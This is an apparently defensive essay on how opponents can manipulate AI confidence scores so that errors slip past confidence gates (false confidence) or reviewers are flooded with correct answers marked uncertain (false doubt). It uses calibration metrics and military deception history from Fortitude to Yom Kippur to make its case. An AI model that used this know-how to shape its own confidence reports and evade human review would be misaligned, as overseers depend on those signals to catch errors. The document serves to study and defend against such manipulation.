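# How adversaries can manipulate the confidence signals that human overseers of AI rely on

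## What a confidence signal is and how an opponent can misuse it

A confidence signal is an AI system's report of how likely its answer is to be right. Software that reads invoices attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each figure it extracts, a chatbot writes that it is "fairly certain", a forecasting model gives a range, and a medical classifier returns two possible diagnoses or declines to give one. The overseer is the person, team or automatic rule that decides what to do with the answer. Few overseers have time to check every answer, so they use the signal to choose which ones to accept, check or refuse. An opponent who can change the signal can therefore influence which answers overseers check, and may not need to change any answers.

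### From input to action

Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, describes how Microsoft's document-reading service processes a document such as an invoice. A language model extracts the total from a scan, $14,228.02 in Filcik's example, and links it to the spot on the page that supports it. A separate model, trained for the purpose, scores the extraction between 0 and 1. The customer's software can then let the payment go ahead if the score clears a threshold, and otherwise send it to a clerk, who sees the figure next to its source on the page and decides.

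The chain runs from input to model, to score, to a gate or a display, to the overseer, and then to an action such as paying the bill. A confidence gate is a rule that accepts answers above a threshold and defers the rest. Deferral, also called abstention, means sending the case to a human or to another process. Microsoft says one large insurer that routed documents by score and source link cut its human review by nearly half, so the score played a large part in determining which documents people checked.

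In other systems, the confidence signal goes straight to a person. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women through breast screening at 12 German sites. The AI software tagged 56.7% of the examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It scored a small group as highly suspicious and raised an alert if the radiologist had just read one of these as harmless. Radiologists who used the software still read every examination, but their median reading time was 16 seconds for those tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those with no tag and 99 seconds for the highly suspicious group. Normal images are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference the tag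 caused. Reading the examinations tagged "normal" still mattered, because radiologists in the AI-supported group sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest confidence signal comes from the classifier's own output. A neural network that sorts inputs into classes gives each class a raw number, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The largest probability serves as the confidence score. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the score is 0.88. Raising the first logit to 3 increases the score to 0.95, but the top class stays the same. An answer-preserving attack alters the input in a way that changes the confidence signal without changing the answer. The softmax score requires no extra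 computation, but Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that it tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs.

A confidence signal can also come from disagreement between networks or between runs of the same network. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points, and averaging their probabilities gives a lower score where they differ. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect by running one network many times, each time with a random part switched off. An operator can also ask a language model the same question several times and use the share of runs that agree with the most common answer, so three out of five gives 0.6. All of these methods take computing time, and each extra run takes a lot of it when the model writes out long chains of reasoning.

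An easier method is to ask the language model how confident it is. The model writes this stated confidence as a number or phrase next to its answer, so no access to its internals is needed. Filcik warns that language models are notoriously overconfident about their own answers, which is why Microsoft trains a separate model to produce the score. Another way to avoid the problem is to use a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained such probes on forecasting models and found that the probes' estimates matched actual accuracy much better than the models' stated confidence did.

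A prediction set is a list of possible answers, and a longer list signals more doubt. The standard method for producing one, conformal prediction, starts from a batch of cases with known answers. The operator measures how badly the model's scores fit the right answer in each case, then picks the cut-off that would have kept the right answer in, say, 90% of them (with a small correction for the size of the batch). For a new case, the system lists every answer that passes the cut-off. The method guarantees that the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model, provided that the new cases are statistically interchangeable with the old batch. An opponent who chooses the inputs can violate that condition, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

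### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two ways, and one does not bring the other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence: of all the answers with a score of 70%, about 70% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into confidence bands, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps with each band weighted by its size:

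ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in band b − average confidence in band b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. Four made-up signals, all attached to the same 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, show how much the two measures can differ.

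| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC | What a gate can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | Accept everything or defer everything |
| 65% on right answers, 45% on wrong ones | 0.36 | 1 | Separate them perfectly at a threshold of 55% |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 1 | Separate them perfectly at almost any threshold |
| 80% on right answers, 95% on wrong ones | 0.275 | 0 | Accept the wrong answers first |

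In the second row, the gap is 35 points for 900 answers and 45 points for the other 100, so the average gap is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.36. That signal looks terrible on a calibration chart but would make an excellent gate. The signal in the top row is perfectly calibrated, yet it is useless for sorting answers.

Real systems show milder versions of the same split. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) asked the language model Claude Opus 4.8 for the probability that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases, half of them violations. The ECE was 0.16 and the AUROC was 0.83 (here for ranking violations above non-violations, rather than right answers above wrong ones). Saka then had the model score each paragraph of facts and pooled those scores with formulas for combining evidence. The AUROC barely changed, to 0.82, but the ECE rose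 to 0.46. Saka attributes the rise to the pooling's starting base rate, which was the 90% share of violations in the training data. This raised every probability in a sample where the share was 50%.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that recalibration can't fix ranking errors if it keeps the scores in the same order. A gate that accepts the top 85% of cases will accept the same cases, including the same mistakes, before and after recalibration. In their tests on three image classifiers, a common recalibration method improved ECE each time but barely changed the gate's shortfall against an ideal ranking. Ensembles, which can reorder the cases, helped most.

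Even without interference, confidence signals are often mediocre at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks. A single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the other sciences and 0.69 in the humanities group. On law questions it was only 0.57. Running each question twice and combining stated confidence with agreement between the answers raised the three group averages to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75. These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the scores may not carry over, but combining the two signals helped in all three groups.

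ECE is an average over all cases, which is a greater weakness against an opponent, who may care about only a handful. Suppose someone raises the confidence on 20 wrong answers from 40% to 99% in a set of 1,000 answers. ECE can shift by at most 0.028, which someone reading a monthly report might dismiss as noise. AUROC can react more strongly. If there are 100 wrong answers in all, those 20 are a fifth of them, and AUROC can fall by as much as 0.2.

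### A gate with a thousand cases a day

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A system answers 1,000 cases a day, 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. A confidence gate sorts them as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 830 | 20 | 850 |
| Deferred to reviewers | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Without the gate, 90% of the answers that people act on would be right. With it, 97.6% of the accepted answers are right (830 of 850), and the reviewers see 80 of the 100 errors. But nearly half of the answers in their queue need no correction. They can handle 200 cases a day, so they ordinarily have room for 50 more.

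Three of Saka's terms describe such a gate. The auto-clear rate, the share of cases that the gate accepts, is 85% in this example. The caught-error rate, the share of would-be errors that go to review, is 80%. The escaped-error rate, the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, is 2%. After tuning, Saka's own gate for the human-rights cases had a caught-error rate of 96.3% and an escaped-error rate of only 0.5%, with 96.8% accuracy on the cases it cleared. These figures imply that it cleared only about one case in six and left the rest to lawyers. The gate in the example sends far fewer cases to reviewers but lets more errors through.

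The best threshold depends on how bad an accepted error is compared with a deferral. Rabanser sets out a rule that goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957, which assigns a loss of 1 to an accepted error and a loss of c to a deferral. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being right carries an expected loss of 1 − p, so the gate should accept when p is at least 1 − c. If one accepted error is as bad as twenty deferrals, c is 0.05 and the threshold is 95%. But the rule assumes that the confidence score is accurate. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right but a score of 96%, it passes the gate with an expected loss of 0.40, while the overseer believes the expected loss is 0.04.

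### False confidence and false doubt

An opponent can push the signal higher than the answer deserves (false confidence) or lower (false doubt). *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) formulates both as one search problem. The attacker looks for a change to the input, no larger than a fixed limit called the perturbation budget, that makes the system's uncertainty as small as possible for false confidence or as large as possible for false doubt. The formula does not include whether the answer is right, which separates this problem from the older and more familiar one of tricking a classifier into a wrong answer.

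An opponent who makes a system look more confident than it should be can get its errors accepted. Ledda and colleagues give the example of software that counts people in a crowd from video and reports the count to the police with a margin of error. In bad light the count comes out too low, and a wide margin would normally lead the officers to disregard it. If an attacker narrows the margin, the officers trust the low count, which puts people's safety at risk. In the thousand-case example, every wrong answer that an opponent raises above the threshold adds one to the 20 errors that nobody reviews, and very few additions are enough to matter if the opponent can choose which errors they are.

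False doubt wastes the overseer's time and attention, and eventually erodes trust. Ledda and colleagues describe an attacker who raises the reported uncertainty on tumour images that the system has read correctly, so that a doctor must re-examine them. In the thousand-case example, the spare capacity is 50 cases. If an opponent pushes more than 50 right answers below the threshold, the reviewers must rush, let a backlog grow or ask for a lower threshold, and each of those lets errors through. Over time, reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong in the cases they receive also have reason to stop taking deferral seriously, and may then accept errors.

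The opponent can be the model's owner. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender whose model reports low confidence for applicants the lender would rather not serve. Instead of refusing them a loan, the lender sends them to a long and demanding review, and many give up. The model's answers stay accurate, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

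Not every wrong signal is caused by an opponent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The images from those sites differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibration. A defender who sees scores drift has to consider both manipulation and an ordinary change in the data, and an opponent may well prefer changes that look like ordinary drift.

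Students of military deception draw a similar distinction between misleading deception, which makes the target sure of one wrong conclusion, and ambiguity-increasing deception, which keeps the target unsure. Their cases and the related studies of surprise attack are the place to begin, because they record how manipulated certainty affected real decision-makers. A defender can then identify who could tamper with the signal and at what point in the chain. The next step is to test the score itself in image and language models, then the review queue when it is flooded with cases falsely marked as uncertain, and then the people who read the signal. The results show where to harden the score and how tightly a defender can bound its movement. The last step is to write rules for acting on a signal that someone may be manipulating.

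## How military deceivers made their targets certain and wrong

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) sorts deceptions by what they do to the target's certainty. The CIA paid for the work, which a group at the US Naval Postgraduate School carried out soon after Britain and the United States had declassified files on their Second World War deceptions. The group defines deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage, so a deception succeeds only if the target acts on the false belief and the action helps the deceiver. People often credit a deception with success when the target believed it but did not act in a way that helped the deceiver, so the record tends to look better than it should.

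### Two kinds of deception

An attacker's preparations normally reveal the plan gradually. In an ambiguity-increasing (A-type) deception, the deceiver tries to create false doubt by adding enough plausible alternatives that the target stays unsure of the plan. The threats also have to be serious, or the target can ignore them. A target that waits for better information gives the attacker time, and one that prepares for every possibility spreads its forces thinly. A misleading (M-type) deception creates false confidence by making one wrong alternative look so likely that the target concentrates on it, which leaves the attacker freer everywhere else.

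Most strategic deceivers seem to aim for the M-type because it offers the larger payoff. But it works fully only if the target is sure enough of the wrong answer to commit everything to it, which prudent commanders seldom do. Daniel and colleagues therefore suggest placing outcomes on a scale from complete misdirection to complete confusion, and find that operations usually drift towards confusion. Even a target that resists the false story or puts off deciding has one more possibility to worry about.

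*Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), a study of surprise and deception in 16 wars, had already advised planners to prepare for a deception that fails. A plan with one real objective and one false one is elegant, but an enemy that doesn't notice the false one will probably anticipate the real attack. Whaley recommends adding another false objective. If the main lie fails, the enemy still has to choose between the remaining possibilities, with roughly even odds of choosing wrongly.

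### Bodyguard and Fortitude

By early 1944 the Germans expected the Allies to invade France across the English Channel but did not know where or when. Landings from the sea are most vulnerable before the attackers secure a beachhead. The Allies therefore needed to stop German troops elsewhere in Europe from moving to the Channel, and those already on the Channel from moving to Normandy.

For the rest of Europe, Plan Bodyguard, the overall deception plan, worked mainly by adding uncertainty. The Allies staged threats against Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more believable than others, but they had to consider a much wider range of possibilities. This helped keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that Germany needed more in France.

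Bodyguard also contained a plan called Fortitude. Its southern part, Fortitude South, was meant to persuade the Germans that the Normandy landings were only the prelude to a much larger invasion at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The campaign therefore moved from suggesting many possible invasions to suggesting a single false one. Deceptions usually drift the other way, but this shift happened because the planners gave different jobs to different parts of the plan, so it does not show that a confused enemy tends to become convinced.

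The false invasion was believable only if the Allies seemed to have an army that could carry it out. They had learned this in 1943, when a series of deceptions called Cockade simulated a cross-Channel invasion for early September. German intelligence judged that Britain lacked the resources to attempt one that summer. The German air force avoided the damaging battles the planners had hoped to provoke, and German troops continued to leave for the Eastern Front. For Fortitude, the deceivers gave the enemy a false picture of the Allied order of battle, the list of units and their positions. The Allies had only 35 to 40 divisions available for a cross-Channel invasion, so they invented a force of twice that number. The supposed threat to Calais came from the First US Army Group, a largely fictitious formation in south-east England under General George Patton.

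The deceivers then supplied evidence of this force through many channels at once. They simulated troop concentrations and radio traffic, spread rumours, and arranged bombing raids that fitted a landing at Calais.

Double agents were especially valuable. British intelligence controlled the whole German spy network in Britain, so the same people prepared the agents' reports and could make them confirm one another. The Germans had few other sources to check the reports against, since Britain is an island and German air reconnaissance had declined. The spymasters in Germany also had a reason not to look too closely, because their pay depended on their agents' performance. It seemed to the British that the Germans would sooner forgive an agent's worst mistakes than consider that the agent had changed sides. Three days after the Normandy landings, the Spanish double agent Juan Pujol García, whom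 the British called Garbo, reported that they were a diversion and the main attack was still to come. The German high command soon halted reinforcements on their way to Normandy, and many historians give the message some of the credit.

When codebreakers decoded German messages quickly enough, the planners could also see how Hitler and his staff were interpreting the false evidence. John Bevan, who directed British deception, gave this intelligence, known as Ultra, full credit for making it possible to sustain the more complicated stories. The questions that German controllers sent to their agents also revealed what the Germans were worried about.

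The Allies expected the Germans to stop believing the Calais story soon after the size of the Normandy invasion became clear. When the Germans went on believing it, the deceivers kept up the threat from Patton's army for nearly two months. For six weeks after D-Day, powerful German army and SS forces stayed near Calais to repel an invasion that the Allies did not intend to launch. Just before D-Day, Hitler and most German generals had been quite sure, but not certain, that the main attack would come at Calais. They continued to consider other sites and kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude South at that point about three-quarters of the way towards complete misdirection.

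### Barbarossa and October 2023

Stalin came closer to complete certainty. Germany could not hide the army it was assembling on the Soviet border in 1941, so it presented the build-up as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum before attacking. This was reasonable given Hitler's behaviour before he invaded Czechoslovakia and Poland, and well-informed observers in many countries expected the same. According to Daniel and colleagues, the idea seems to have started as a rumour, not as a German plan, and Hitler then reinforced it. As long as no ultimatum arrived, an attack did not seem imminent.

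German security was poor in the weeks before the attack on 22 June, and dozens of clues reached the Soviet government. Stalin apparently dismissed the warnings as Allied provocations, so the leaks helped the deception. He even threatened to silence one of his own agents for correctly predicting the attack. Daniel and colleagues quote Whaley's conclusion that the ultimatum story made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong."

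A settled belief also helped Hamas, which governed Gaza, to surprise Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli leaders thought they had deterred Hamas and that it was more interested in money, work permits and running the territory than in a war. Hamas encouraged this view, for example by staying out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed plan for a mass attack more than a year before, but officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. Hamas and its allies then broke through the border fence at dozens of points and killed about 1,200 people. It is hard to say how much their deception strengthened a belief that Israeli leaders already held.

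### Belief, channels and feedback

Deceiving people is easier when the deception reinforces what they already believe, because people with a firm expectation tend to ignore contrary evidence or distort it to fit. In a collection of 131 historical cases, deceivers played to the enemy's preconceptions in 110 (84%), and they were more likely to achieve surprise when they did.

Changing a belief takes more effort. After the Allied victories in North Africa in 1943, Sicily was the obvious next target to both sides. British intelligence therefore dressed a corpse as a military courier, gave it false plans for an attack on Sardinia, and put it into the sea off Spain. Hitler initialled the German intelligence report on the papers and changed his orders immediately. The British also spread rumours and signals that pointed to several other places, and twice pretended to postpone invasions that they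 had never planned. The Germans weakened their forces on Sicily, but they seem to have ended up confused about the place and date rather than convinced that the target was Sardinia.

Daniel and colleagues use psychological experiments to explain when such a reversal can succeed. People tend to follow their expectations when they are relaxed and see no important decision ahead. They also do so under severe time pressure, when they look for support for the view they already hold. They are most open to contrary evidence when a decision matters and they have time to think. A deceiver who needs to change someone's mind should therefore choose an alert target. This is a problem for any defence that relies on telling people to pay attention, although alert people should also be harder to fool with a lie that only confirms what they already believe.

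Deceivers can also create an expectation slowly. In February 1942 the German warships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* dashed through the English Channel undetected by British radar. The Germans had gradually increased their jamming of the coastal radar, and the British got used to it without realising that their equipment had become almost useless.

Several sources that agree are more persuasive than one, whether a deceiver is reinforcing a belief or trying to replace it. But they may agree only because the deceiver controls them all. Controlling every source also prevents contradictory reports, which may matter just as much. In the Mediterranean, the British never controlled all of Germany's sources, and independent German agents kept reporting their own observations and hearsay. Deception there was less precise and less predictable than in England. Despite running a false network themselves,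 the British failed to recognise one in the Netherlands, where German military intelligence ran all the Allied agents for several years.

A good deception also contains a lot of truth, 80 to 90% by one expert's estimate. The target can check the true details as events unfold, and each one confirmed makes it easier to explain away the few that do not fit.

The deceiver then uses feedback to decide whether to continue, adapt or stop. Relying on feedback is also a weakness, because a target that realises what the deceiver is watching can send false reactions back through the same channel. Covert sources such as Ultra were so valuable partly because the Germans did not know that anyone was reading their messages.

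### The maxims, and what happened to them in Ukraine

Daniel and colleagues compare the lessons in a September 1944 report by a deception planner at Allied headquarters with those in a review that the German general Hans von Greiffenberg wrote six years later. Both writers insisted on strict secrecy, central direction, and a plausible story confirmed by more than one source. Surprisingly, neither told planners to exploit what the target already believes.

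Around 1980 a CIA research programme drew on wartime cases, psychology and game theory to produce a fuller list of ten maxims, which later entered US military doctrine.

| Maxim | Advice to the deceiver |
|---|---|
| Magruder's principle | Reinforce what the target already believes instead of trying to change it |
| Limits of human information processing | Exploit people's habit of generalising from a few cases and missing slow changes |
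| Multiple forms of surprise | Mislead the target about several things, such as time, place, strength and method |
| Jones's dilemma | Control as many of the target's sources as possible, since each uncontrolled one makes deception harder |
| Choice of type | Try to make the target sure of something false, rather than unsure of the truth |
| Husbanding of assets | Save a trusted false source for an occasion that justifies losing it |
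| Sequencing | Arrange the false signals so that the story lasts, and leave the riskiest until late |
| Feedback | Find out how the target is reacting |
| The monkey's paw | Watch for unwanted effects, including effects on your own side |
| Careful placement | Do not make the false evidence too easy to find |

In 1862, the Confederate general John Magruder exploited his opponent's belief that he faced a much larger army. R. V. Jones worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War.

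The evidence for these rules is uneven. Both wartime authors considered secrecy essential, but it failed badly before Barbarossa and the attack still came as a surprise. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten "windfalls", cases in which valuable information seemed to fall into an enemy's hands by accident. The targets believed all five that were plants and rejected four of the five that were genuine, so they judged nine out of ten wrongly. The sample is very small, and its compiler may have remembered the most striking cases, but it doesn't support the idea that suspicion alone protects a target. The deceivers had taken care to make the loss of the planted documents plausible, as the last maxim advises.

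The US Army has not applied such lessons consistently. Monroe (2012), in *Deception*, reviewed about a century of its doctrine and found that it went from emphasizing deception to neglecting it and back. Monroe attributes this mainly to an American preference for wearing the enemy down and to how strong Americans thought their country was compared with its adversaries.

In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) examine the principles and maxims in light of the war in Ukraine, where they made several research visits. They still distinguish A-type from M-type deception, and they set out current US and NATO principles, which fill the gap in the wartime advice. NATO tells planners to reinforce the target's existing beliefs and to choose a story that the target's own intelligence can check in the time available. Under US doctrine, a plan must also lead the enemy commander to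 a particular decision.

Ryan and Singer judge these principles still useful, but they find that new technology has made deception harder. Drones, commercial satellites and other sensors monitor the battlefield, and both sides can quickly direct precise weapons at what they find. In terms of Jones's dilemma, the target now has many more sources that the deceiver does not control. The same technology also offers new ways to create false signals. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles, with drones overhead, then attacked elsewhere and took a section of trench without any soldier crossing the line. The Russians had expected neither the place nor the form of the attack, which fits the maxim about multiple forms of surprise. Ryan and Singer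 note that a deceiver may now aim at the human mind, the machines that people rely on, or both.

Deception can be hard to separate from the real plan, as a larger operation shows. In the summer of 2022, Ukrainian officials talked openly about an offensive towards Kherson in the south. Russia moved troops there, and in September Ukraine broke through a thinly held part of the front in the Kharkiv region. But the Kherson offensive was also real, and Ukraine retook the city in November, so the public talk had reinforced a Russian expectation that was largely correct.

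### How often deception works

Whaley assembled the best-known data on this question, 168 battles from wars between 1914 and 1968. Of these, 68 were cases of strategic surprise or strategic deception, a list Whaley believed to be almost complete. Another 47 were selected tactical examples. Whaley chose the remaining 53 because specific evidence showed that neither surprise nor deception had played a part.

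Whaley concluded from these cases that the deceiver almost always succeeds, however skilled the victim is at deception. The British were expert deceivers, but for more than a year after Hitler cancelled his plan to invade Britain, they still believed he intended to. Whaley also argued that deception explains most strategic surprises better than the difficulty of picking out warnings from background noise, which was then the standard explanation for Pearl Harbor.

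The collection cannot give a reliable success rate, however. Surprise or deception appears in 115 of the 168 battles (68%), but this only reflects how many battles of each kind Whaley included, and Whaley wrote that they were not statistical samples. The search for cases was also biased. Only six were already labeled "deception" when Whaley came across them. About halfway through the research, Whaley made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception wherever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to uncover hidden deceptions, but it will tend to find more of them behind surprises than anywhere else. Whaley was also never comfortable with the study's crude measure of surprise, since every battle probably contains some surprise for both sides.

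Failed deceptions are less likely than successful ones to be recorded. A target that never noticed a false signal cannot report it, and a deceiver has little reason to publicise an attempt that achieved nothing. Suppose that deceivers make 100 attempts and half of them succeed. If 90% of the successes are recorded but only 30% of the failures are, a reader will find 45 successes and 15 failures, and deception will seem to work three times out of four.

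Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* avoids some of this bias by sampling 40 historical battles at random. It estimates that commanders use deception in 30 to 53% of operations, far below earlier estimates of more than 80%. The sample is small, so this range is rough, and it measures how often commanders try deception, not how often it works. But the gap suggests that collections of famous cases can greatly exaggerate how common deception is.

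Successful deceivers often had other advantages. Daniel and colleagues point out that the most elaborate deceptions come from the side with the initiative, which can choose when to act and has time to prepare. From 1939 to mid-1942, when Britain was on the defensive, most of its deceptions were camouflage and decoys to draw German weapons away from their targets. German deception declined as Germany ran short of time, resources and information. When a strong attacker uses deception and wins, its strength may explain more of the victory than the deception does.

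Self-deception makes the effect even harder to measure. The United States accepted India's assurances that its nuclear research was peaceful, because believing them allowed nuclear sales to continue. India, which had not needed an elaborate scheme, tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. Daniel and colleagues admit that the two most common kinds of deception, reinforcing a false belief and adding to existing doubt, are also the hardest to evaluate, because nobody can know what the target would have done without them. They ask, for example, whether Israel would have misjudged Arab intentions in 1973 even without the false signs of calm.

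R. F. Hesketh, who worked on Fortitude and later wrote its history, had the same difficulty with the Germans at Calais. He could study what they believed and why, but not what they would have done without the deception. His history recalls Aesop's fly, which sat on the axle of a chariot and took credit for the dust the chariot raised.

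## How noise, false alarms and timing led to surprise

An attacker can achieve surprise without telling a convincing lie. The target may lose true warnings among irrelevant ones, or it may have raised so many false alarms that nobody wants to raise another. An opponent can also behave harmlessly until surprise would be most useful.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, killing 2,403 Americans and damaging or destroying much of the Pacific Fleet. The attack caught the American government unprepared, even though its codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year under a programme called Magic.

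Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, explained the attack's success with two terms from information theory. Signals are pieces of evidence that point to what the enemy is going to do, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading material around them. Wohlstetter blamed the surprise on "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not on a lack of relevant ones. Signals that are easy to recognize after an attack have several possible meanings before it. In Washington, officials also had to pick them out from a flood of reports about the war in Europe.

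The way officials handled the evidence made this worse. To protect the secret, they let only a few people see the Magic messages, and only briefly. Each of these people assumed that the others would read the messages the same way. No person or agency ever had all the signals at once. Wohlstetter also examines how three earlier alerts that year, on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October, affected people's reactions in December.

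A review of two later books on the attack, in The New York Review of Books, rejects this explanation. Between 1 August and 6 December the Americans deciphered 59 Japanese ship-movement messages about the Philippines, 23 about the Panama Canal and only 20 about Pearl Harbor. An analyst who ranked the three targets by these counts would have put Pearl Harbor last. None of the intercepts mentioned an attack there, and the Japanese strike force kept complete radio silence on its way. On the reviewer's account, the United States failed to collect the intelligence it needed, rather than failing to analyse what it had. To predict the raid, the reviewer argues, it would have needed to place spies in Japanese government offices years earlier, fly regular reconnaissance over the Japanese fleet or station listening ships near Japan.

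The two positions are closer than they sound. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, notes Wohlstetter's admission that none of the last-minute lists of likely targets included Pearl Harbor, and that nobody in Washington knew the hour of the attack or how much risk Japan would accept. The reviewer is probably right that no analyst could have forecast the raid with confidence, but the evidence justified precautions. In September the Americans learned that Japan had divided Pearl Harbor into five areas to track the ships there more precisely, but nobody told the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel. On 27 November the army's chief of staff warned the army commander in Hawaii that hostile action was possible at any moment. The commander replied that he had put his forces on alert against sabotage, and nobody told him to do more. On the morning of the attack, radar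 operators detected the approaching Japanese planes, but their lieutenant told them not to worry.

Defenders need to know whether evidence is buried or missing, because the remedies differ. Better sorting helps when the evidence is buried. When it is missing, neither sorting nor a new alarm threshold will help much, just as no threshold can make an AI confidence score with an AUROC of 0.5 useful. In both cases, Wohlstetter's advice was that "No magic, in code or otherwise, will provide certainty", so plans have to work without it. Kirkpatrick thought this too gloomy, since the United States had fixed many of its intelligence system's weaknesses after the war. Eleven years after Wohlstetter's book came out, Israel had plentiful intelligence about its neighbours, but its defence plan depended on certainty.

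### A "low probability" of war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel relied on reservists for much of its army and needed time to call them up. Only the military's Intelligence Branch evaluated the evidence about enemy plans, so the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister all received the same estimate of how likely war was. That estimate was their confidence signal, and they had no second one to compare it with.

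The government set up a commission of inquiry in November 1973 under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) gave three reasons why the Intelligence Branch had failed.

One was a belief that Israelis came to call "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The Commission also blamed an assurance to the army by the head of the branch, Major-General Eli Zeira, that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The army built its defence plans on this assurance, and the Commission found no grounds for it. Finally, the branch received many warnings in the days before the war and explained them away.

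Events the previous spring help explain Zeira's authority. The journalist Ron Ben-Yishai, in *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory*, writes that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned in May 1973 that war was imminent. Zeira doubted it, the army went on an alert called Blue-White, and no attack came, which raised Zeira's reputation. According to Ben-Yishai, this is why the prime minister, defence minister and chief of staff set aside their own worries in October, when the Mossad's director warned of a coordinated attack and Zeira disagreed again.

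But it is not clear that the spring alarm was false. According to many accounts, Egypt and Syria were about to attack and Israel deterred them, partly by mobilising some of its reserves. Ben-Yishai says that they planned to attack in May, but that the Syrian president backed out at the last minute because he wanted more Soviet tanks. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to dispute the deterrence story. According to the article, Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent, and they called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

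These versions support different judgments of the people who raised the alarm. If Israel deterred the attack, the warning was right and useful. If Syria postponed it, the warning was right about the plan but wrong about the date. Zeira's doubts deserved the full credit they received only if no attack was near. Wohlstetter had pointed out that intelligence forecasts rest on moves the enemy can nearly always reverse, so an alarm isn't necessarily a mistake when no attack follows. The minutes are better evidence than later memories of what Israeli leaders believed, but they cannot establish what Egypt and Syria intended.

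According to the same article, the condition that the conception set for war was met in April 1973, when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt. The government responded by telling the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, which proved to be the right date. Ben-Yishai credits the readiness period with new armoured units, more ammunition and reservists who reached the front in hours instead of days. Yet in late September the Intelligence Branch was still judging the evidence by the conception.

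By then Egypt and Syria had massed forces along their front lines on an unprecedented scale. The Intelligence Branch decided that the Syrians were deploying for defence and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise like those of earlier years. Egypt had encouraged this reading by using the exercise as cover for the attack, and the earlier exercises made that cover believable.

On 5 October, the day before the war, the branch sent out a review with a long list of signs that Egypt and Syria were ready to attack. Five of its six senior analysts on the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the summary still put the probability of war at "low", and for some scenarios "lower than low". Because the summary gave a single estimate, the review's readers did not know about the disagreement, which would probably have alarmed them more than anything else in the document.

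The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, were uneasy. According to The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment*, they accepted Zeira's estimate because they trusted a set of secret taps on Arab communication lines to warn them in time. Israel was saving the taps for a real emergency because using them risked exposing them, but while they were switched off, the lack of a warning from them was no reason for reassurance. The Agranat Commission later criticised Zeira for "exaggerated caution" in failing to use additional measures that might have revealed important information.

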